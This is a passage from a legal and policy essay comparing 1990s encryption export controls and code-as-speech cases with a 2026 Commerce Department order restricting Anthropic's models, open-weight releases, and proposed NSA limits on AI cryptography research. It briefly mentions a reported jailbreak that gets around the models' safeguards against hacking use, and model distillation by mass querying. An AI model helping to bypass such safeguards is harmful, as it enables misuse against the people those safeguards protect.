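The precedent came from a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him he could export his textbook without a licence but not the programs. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning much as Nelson later did. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* and held that the First Amendment protects source code.

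Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, gives a careful account of the ruling. The Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It treated all source code as protected, whereas *Bernstein* had relied on evidence of how cryptographers used it. But it allowed the code's function to count in the government's favour when a court decides whether a regulation is justified. For that decision it chose intermediate scrutiny, the test Richey had applied to Karn's disk when he ruled against Karn. The Sixth Circuit sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules passed.

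*Universal City Studios v. Corley*, decided by the Second Circuit in 2001, shows that code can count as speech and still be restricted. Eric Corley had posted a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs, in both source and object code, and a copyright law forbade distributing such tools. The court agreed that both kinds of code can be speech when one programmer is communicating with another, which went further than *Bernstein*. But it upheld the law against Corley because the law applied to the program only for its ability to make a computer decrypt a disc, and the judges held that an instruction to a machine is not speech.

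### *Defense Distributed*

The most important recent ruling on whether code is speech concerns guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making firearms on a 3D printer, including a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give digital instructions that could program a printer to make a gun to anyone in the state without a manufacturer's licence. The company sued, arguing that all computer code is protected speech. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against the company.

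Krause, writing for a unanimous panel, agreed that the First Amendment can cover code but held that a court cannot assume it does. Purely functional code, with no expressive purpose or use, falls outside the amendment. She rejected the musical score comparison because performing music is always expressive, while a program can carry out a task without expressing anything. She also wrote that an act is not protected just because it could teach somebody something, and used the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example that kicking a person in the shins is an excellent way to convey the idea of doing so.

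She told courts to consider the type of code, its purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what, if anything, it communicates. Snuffle would probably pass this test, because Bernstein wrote it to demonstrate an idea to other cryptographers and it could not encrypt anything by itself. The PGP books are a harder case, since their publishers meant readers to scan and compile the code. But PGP's makers also wanted other cryptographers to check it, which is communication between people.

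Krause upheld the dismissal because the company's complaint did not explain what the gun files contained or how people used them, and the company had declined an offer to add the missing facts. She did not find that the files were purely functional. Some were plain text about gun laws, which the New Jersey statute did not cover. The ruling therefore sets a test without showing how a well-documented claim would fare under it. She called *Bernstein* "illuminating" but noted that it had been vacated.

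On 10 August 2026, the company asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. Blackman and Flores (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, argue on its behalf that the Third Circuit has openly departed from *Junger*, under which function matters only after a court has accepted that code is speech. They say the files need further software, equipment and human judgment to print anything, much as Fletcher had said that source code needs a compiler. They also report that a federal district court in Florida adopted Krause's test within two weeks. The conflict with *Junger* is real, but the thin complaint makes this an awkward case for resolving it. Blackman and Flores also ask whether the lawsuit belonged in Texas or New Jersey, so the justices could take the case without deciding the question about code.

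New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but the Supreme Court requested a response on 24 September, and the state filed its brief opposing review on 25 November (*Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey*, Supreme Court docket, 2026). As of 2 December 2026, the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case.

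## Whether the episode is a guide to controlling AI models

On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two most capable models from the American maker of the Claude AI models. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The order applied to foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

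According to Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), the order was the first US export control on an AI model rather than on the chips used to train it. Officials cited a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop people from using the models for hacking. The department reversed the order about three weeks later.

EFF argued that the order raised the same free speech concerns as the old encryption controls, and recalled that its campaign in the 1990s had helped to establish that "code is speech". That principle gave its argument little support, because the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its *Bernstein* opinion and Anthropic was not trying to publish any code. EFF had a stronger objection, which was that officials had acted without clear standards against a company already in dispute with the administration, while leaving comparable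 models alone. Fletcher had likewise objected mainly that the encryption rules let officials decide as they liked.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

The order relied on the Commerce Department's export rules, the EAR. The department normally controls items by putting them on a published list, but it can also tell a company by private letter that a particular export now needs a licence, as it did with Anthropic. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners from every country. It also notes that the department did not explain which military-intelligence uses it had in mind.

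Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, just as sending an item out of the country does. Lawyers call this kind of release a deemed export. An engineer in the United States who shows a foreign colleague the design of a controlled chip may have exported the design to the colleague's home country.

It is harder to say whether a foreigner's use of an AI model counts as a release. When somebody in Paris sends Fable a prompt, Anthropic's computers do the calculation and return some text. The user never sees the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, or the program that runs them. Harvard Law Review argues that this is not a release. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that neither "merely seeing an item briefly" nor having potential access to technology is necessarily a release.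 It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. Giving a foreign employee the weights themselves probably would count as a release.

The department's best reply is that a model's abilities can be copied by distillation, in which somebody sends the model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this to its models. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to object code. A programmer can, with effort, work back from object code to source code, yet the EAR leave object code out of the definition of a deemed export. That is a good reading of the rule, but it doesn't reduce the danger of distillation.

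To get around the problem, Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to make a controlled item. This could cover instructions for building a missile part, but the June order also stopped foreigners from making ordinary requests, such as asking for a soup recipe. He called the department's legal authority plausible, while Harvard Law Review considered it novel and uncertain. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, about a week before the department backed down.

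### Models that their owners can switch off

Anthropic could make Fable and Mythos unavailable everywhere because it ran them on computers it controlled. PGP ran on other people's machines, so Zimmermann could not have removed it even if ordered to.

Another difference is that Zimmermann wanted PGP to spread, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their best models and keep the weights secret. A ban on exporting the weights therefore mostly requires them to do what they already want to. The government also has only a few large companies to deal with, and they have far more to lose by defying it than a programmer on Usenet had.

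Secrecy can still fail. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without Anthropic, and a competitor could distil it without stealing anything. Other developers publish their weights on purpose, which makes the comparison with PGP much closer. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Anyone can download its weights, run it and modify it, so neither American officials nor Moonshot can switch it off. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that even sceptics rated it about level with strong public models.

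Graylin and Rosenwasser think export controls push users towards open-weight models. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and advertised access without borders. They write that this was no coincidence. But Z.ai could not have trained a model overnight, so the order can have influenced only the timing and the advertising. They also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among its top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before the order. OpenRouter's customers are also probably not typical, because they have chosen a service that makes switching easy.

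However, anyone who downloads a large model also needs powerful hardware to run it, whereas PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer of the early 1990s. A model with a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) of weights needs at least eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips just to hold them in memory, since each chip has 141 gigabytes. Users can rent such chips, or compress the model with some loss of quality. But the hardware gives governments something physical to control, which they never had with PGP. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

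### The 2025 rule on weights

The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, would have put the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more arithmetic operations, on the export control list. It exempted published weights, however powerful the model.

Exempting published weights from the controls was reasonable, because a licence requirement can help keep secret weights secret but cannot recover weights that people have already downloaded. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the website LessWrong, nevertheless treats the exemption as an unsolved problem and compares the controls to guarding a factory whose blueprints are online. The exemption's weakness was that a developer could apparently escape the controls on a closed model by publishing it. The encryption rules of 1996 had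 no such gap, because they covered electronic source code even after somebody had published it.

In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". That left no entry for model weights on the control list, which helps explain why the department used a private letter against Anthropic a year later.

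### Printing the weights

Publishing even a small AI model as a book would take far more pages than publishing PGP did. Suppose a page has 70 lines of 80 characters, and each character carries six bits, so that the page holds 4,200 bytes. A model with 7 billion weights, rounded to 4 bits each, takes up 3.5 billion bytes and would fill about 830,000 pages, nearly 140 times as many as the PGP 5.0 books. At the 30 seconds a page that Nijssen needed for PGP 5.5, one scanner running day and night would take 289 days to scan them.

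A hundred scanners could scan a printed model of 7 billion weights in three days, so a determined group could manage it. Mistakes might do less harm than they did in PGP's printed binary file. A misread character would change only two weights, and the model would probably still work. But governments have little reason to control a model this small, since people can already download many like it.

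Printing a terabyte of model weights would take about 238 million pages, and the single scanner would need 226 years to scan them. The same data fits on a pocket-sized drive. Paper was a poor way to carry data even in the 1990s, but it mattered then because of its legal status. It would have no comparable legal advantage for weights, because the EAR generally exempt published software in any medium and the 2025 rule would have exempted published weights too.

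Weights on paper could still make a political point. Protesters in the 1990s wore T-shirts printed with a few lines of encryption code, and Muffett, who dismissed a legal article on model weights as "poppycock", predicted that people would be wearing printed weights by 2026. A shirt with as much text as one of these pages would hold 8,400 weights. The 1990s shirts worked as a protest because they carried a complete encryption method, whereas a few thousand weights do nothing on their own.

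### What the 1990s controls achieved

Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls have worked far less well on digital goods than on physical ones. PGP is a good example, but the controls had much more effect on commercial software.

Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, offered Americans a version with 128-bit encryption keys and foreign users one with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found one such key in about eight days by trying values on spare computers, and an intelligence agency with specialised machines could have done it much faster. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> times as long. Many Americans also used the weak version, because companies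 found it easier to distribute one product everywhere.

The controls therefore slowed the adoption of strong encryption by people who used whatever came with their software, while anyone who went looking for PGP could get it. This is close to the delay that Kehl, Wilson and Bankston said the policy aimed for. The controls also weakened security long after they ended. In 2015, researchers found that many web servers still accepted export-strength keys, and that an attacker could trick up-to-date browsers into using them. They named the attacks FREAK and Logjam.

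A similar delay could be worthwhile for AI if people used the time well, for instance to repair software before attackers had a model that could find its flaws. It would do much less against a capable group that was determined to get a particular model and could download it. Controls can also hinder these repairs. EFF cited security experts who complained that the June order kept defenders from using the best models to find and fix vulnerabilities.

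Graylin and Rosenwasser consider the controls on AI chips a failure because Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American ones during three years of restrictions. They suggest the controls may even have hastened this by forcing China to develop cheaper methods. That is possible, but we can't tell from a narrowing gap how large it would have been without the controls. Any verdict on the 1990s has the same problem, since nobody knows how quickly foreign companies would have adopted strong encryption if American companies had been free to sell it.

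### Whether weights are speech

In early 2024 a federal agency asked for public comments on open-weight models. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a response, signed by civil liberties groups and academics, which warned that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment and "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". It cited the cases that treat source code as speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replied that those cases do not extend to weights. (This was the article that Muffett called poppycock.)

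Rozenshtein's argument depends on how people use source code and weights. He prints the source code of a toy model beside some of its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert cannot tell what the weights mean by reading them. Programmers use source code to explain methods to each other, but they use weights mainly to run a model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of the legal risks of licensing AI, likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

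A defender of open weights could answer that scientists publish raw seismograph data even though nobody can read that either. Rozenshtein replies to this objection that weights are mainly used to run a model, not to describe the world. But he overstates his case when he says that courts have avoided treating object code as protected expression. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit accepted that object code can be speech between programmers. A researcher who publishes weights so that colleagues can study the model has a similar claim, though Corley lost his case. Under the Third Circuit's 2026 test, a court would also have to ask who was sending the weights to whom, and why.

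Rozenshtein accepts that people may have a First Amendment right to use a model, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because its object code is not speech. In 2024 he thought this right would rarely protect the distribution of model weights, since most people use models over the Internet. The June 2026 order cut off that use. Users inside the United States therefore had a better free speech argument against the order than anyone who wanted to distribute weights.

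Lawyers also disagree about whether a language model is itself speech. One article in Lawfare calls language models "models of expressive activity" and argues that restrictions on them should face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling reason and has chosen the least restrictive means. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a narrower view. It argues that if ChatGPT names Paul as the best Beatle, everyone at OpenAI may disagree, so it is hard to call the answer a message from one person to another. This argument is persuasive about speakers' rights, but American law also gives some protection to people who want to receive information.

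Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should have First Amendment protections either way. The safeguards that Fletcher took from the film censorship case, such as a firm deadline and prompt court review, are obvious candidates. The government has so far done little of this. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote in October that the administration had not published its framework for AI models, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

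Deadlines for official review are riskier for open-weight models than for hosted ones. If officials run out of time and a company starts selling access to a dangerous model, they can still order the company to stop, but they cannot undo the release of published weights. Congress might reasonably give officials longer to review an open release, but that would delay the developers with the best claim to be communicating with other researchers.

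### The NSA and AI code-breaking

On 2 December 2026, the NSA and American technology companies announced that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than believed. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws were in the underlying mathematics, but they did not affect the new American encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public.

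The NSA is considering limits on AI-powered cryptography research, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report that relies on two unnamed sources. AI company staff might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and customers might no longer be able to look for weaknesses in ciphers. The agency also wants to see significant findings first. The sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at its request. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules, or who would enforce them.

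In the 1990s the NSA wanted to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. The new proposals concern research into breaking encryption, and would apply inside the United States even if nobody exported anything. A dispute from the 1970s, when academics were developing public-key cryptography, is a closer precedent. Diffie and Landau (2002) recount that the government sought the kind of power over cryptography that the Department of Energy claimed over atomic energy. Under the department's doctrine, information is "born classified", or secret from the moment somebody produces it. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers now fear the US government will classify their work and forbid them to see it.

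Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. His argument is stronger here than it would be for the weights of a hosted model, because rivals can discover a mathematical weakness without copying anything, and they now know from the announcement that there is one to find. According to one source, Chinese models are only an estimated 90 days behind American ones. If so, secrecy might gain about three months, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to move their own systems to the new encryption until the first half of 2027.

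In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) argues that limiting this research would leave Americans less safe, because researchers have to find weaknesses before anyone can fix them. He supports responsible disclosure, the practice of warning those who can fix a flaw before publishing it. Anthropic and OpenAI have already consulted the government about what to disclose and when. The NSA could ask for more time before publication without stopping the research, and that would be much easier to justify than the present pause.
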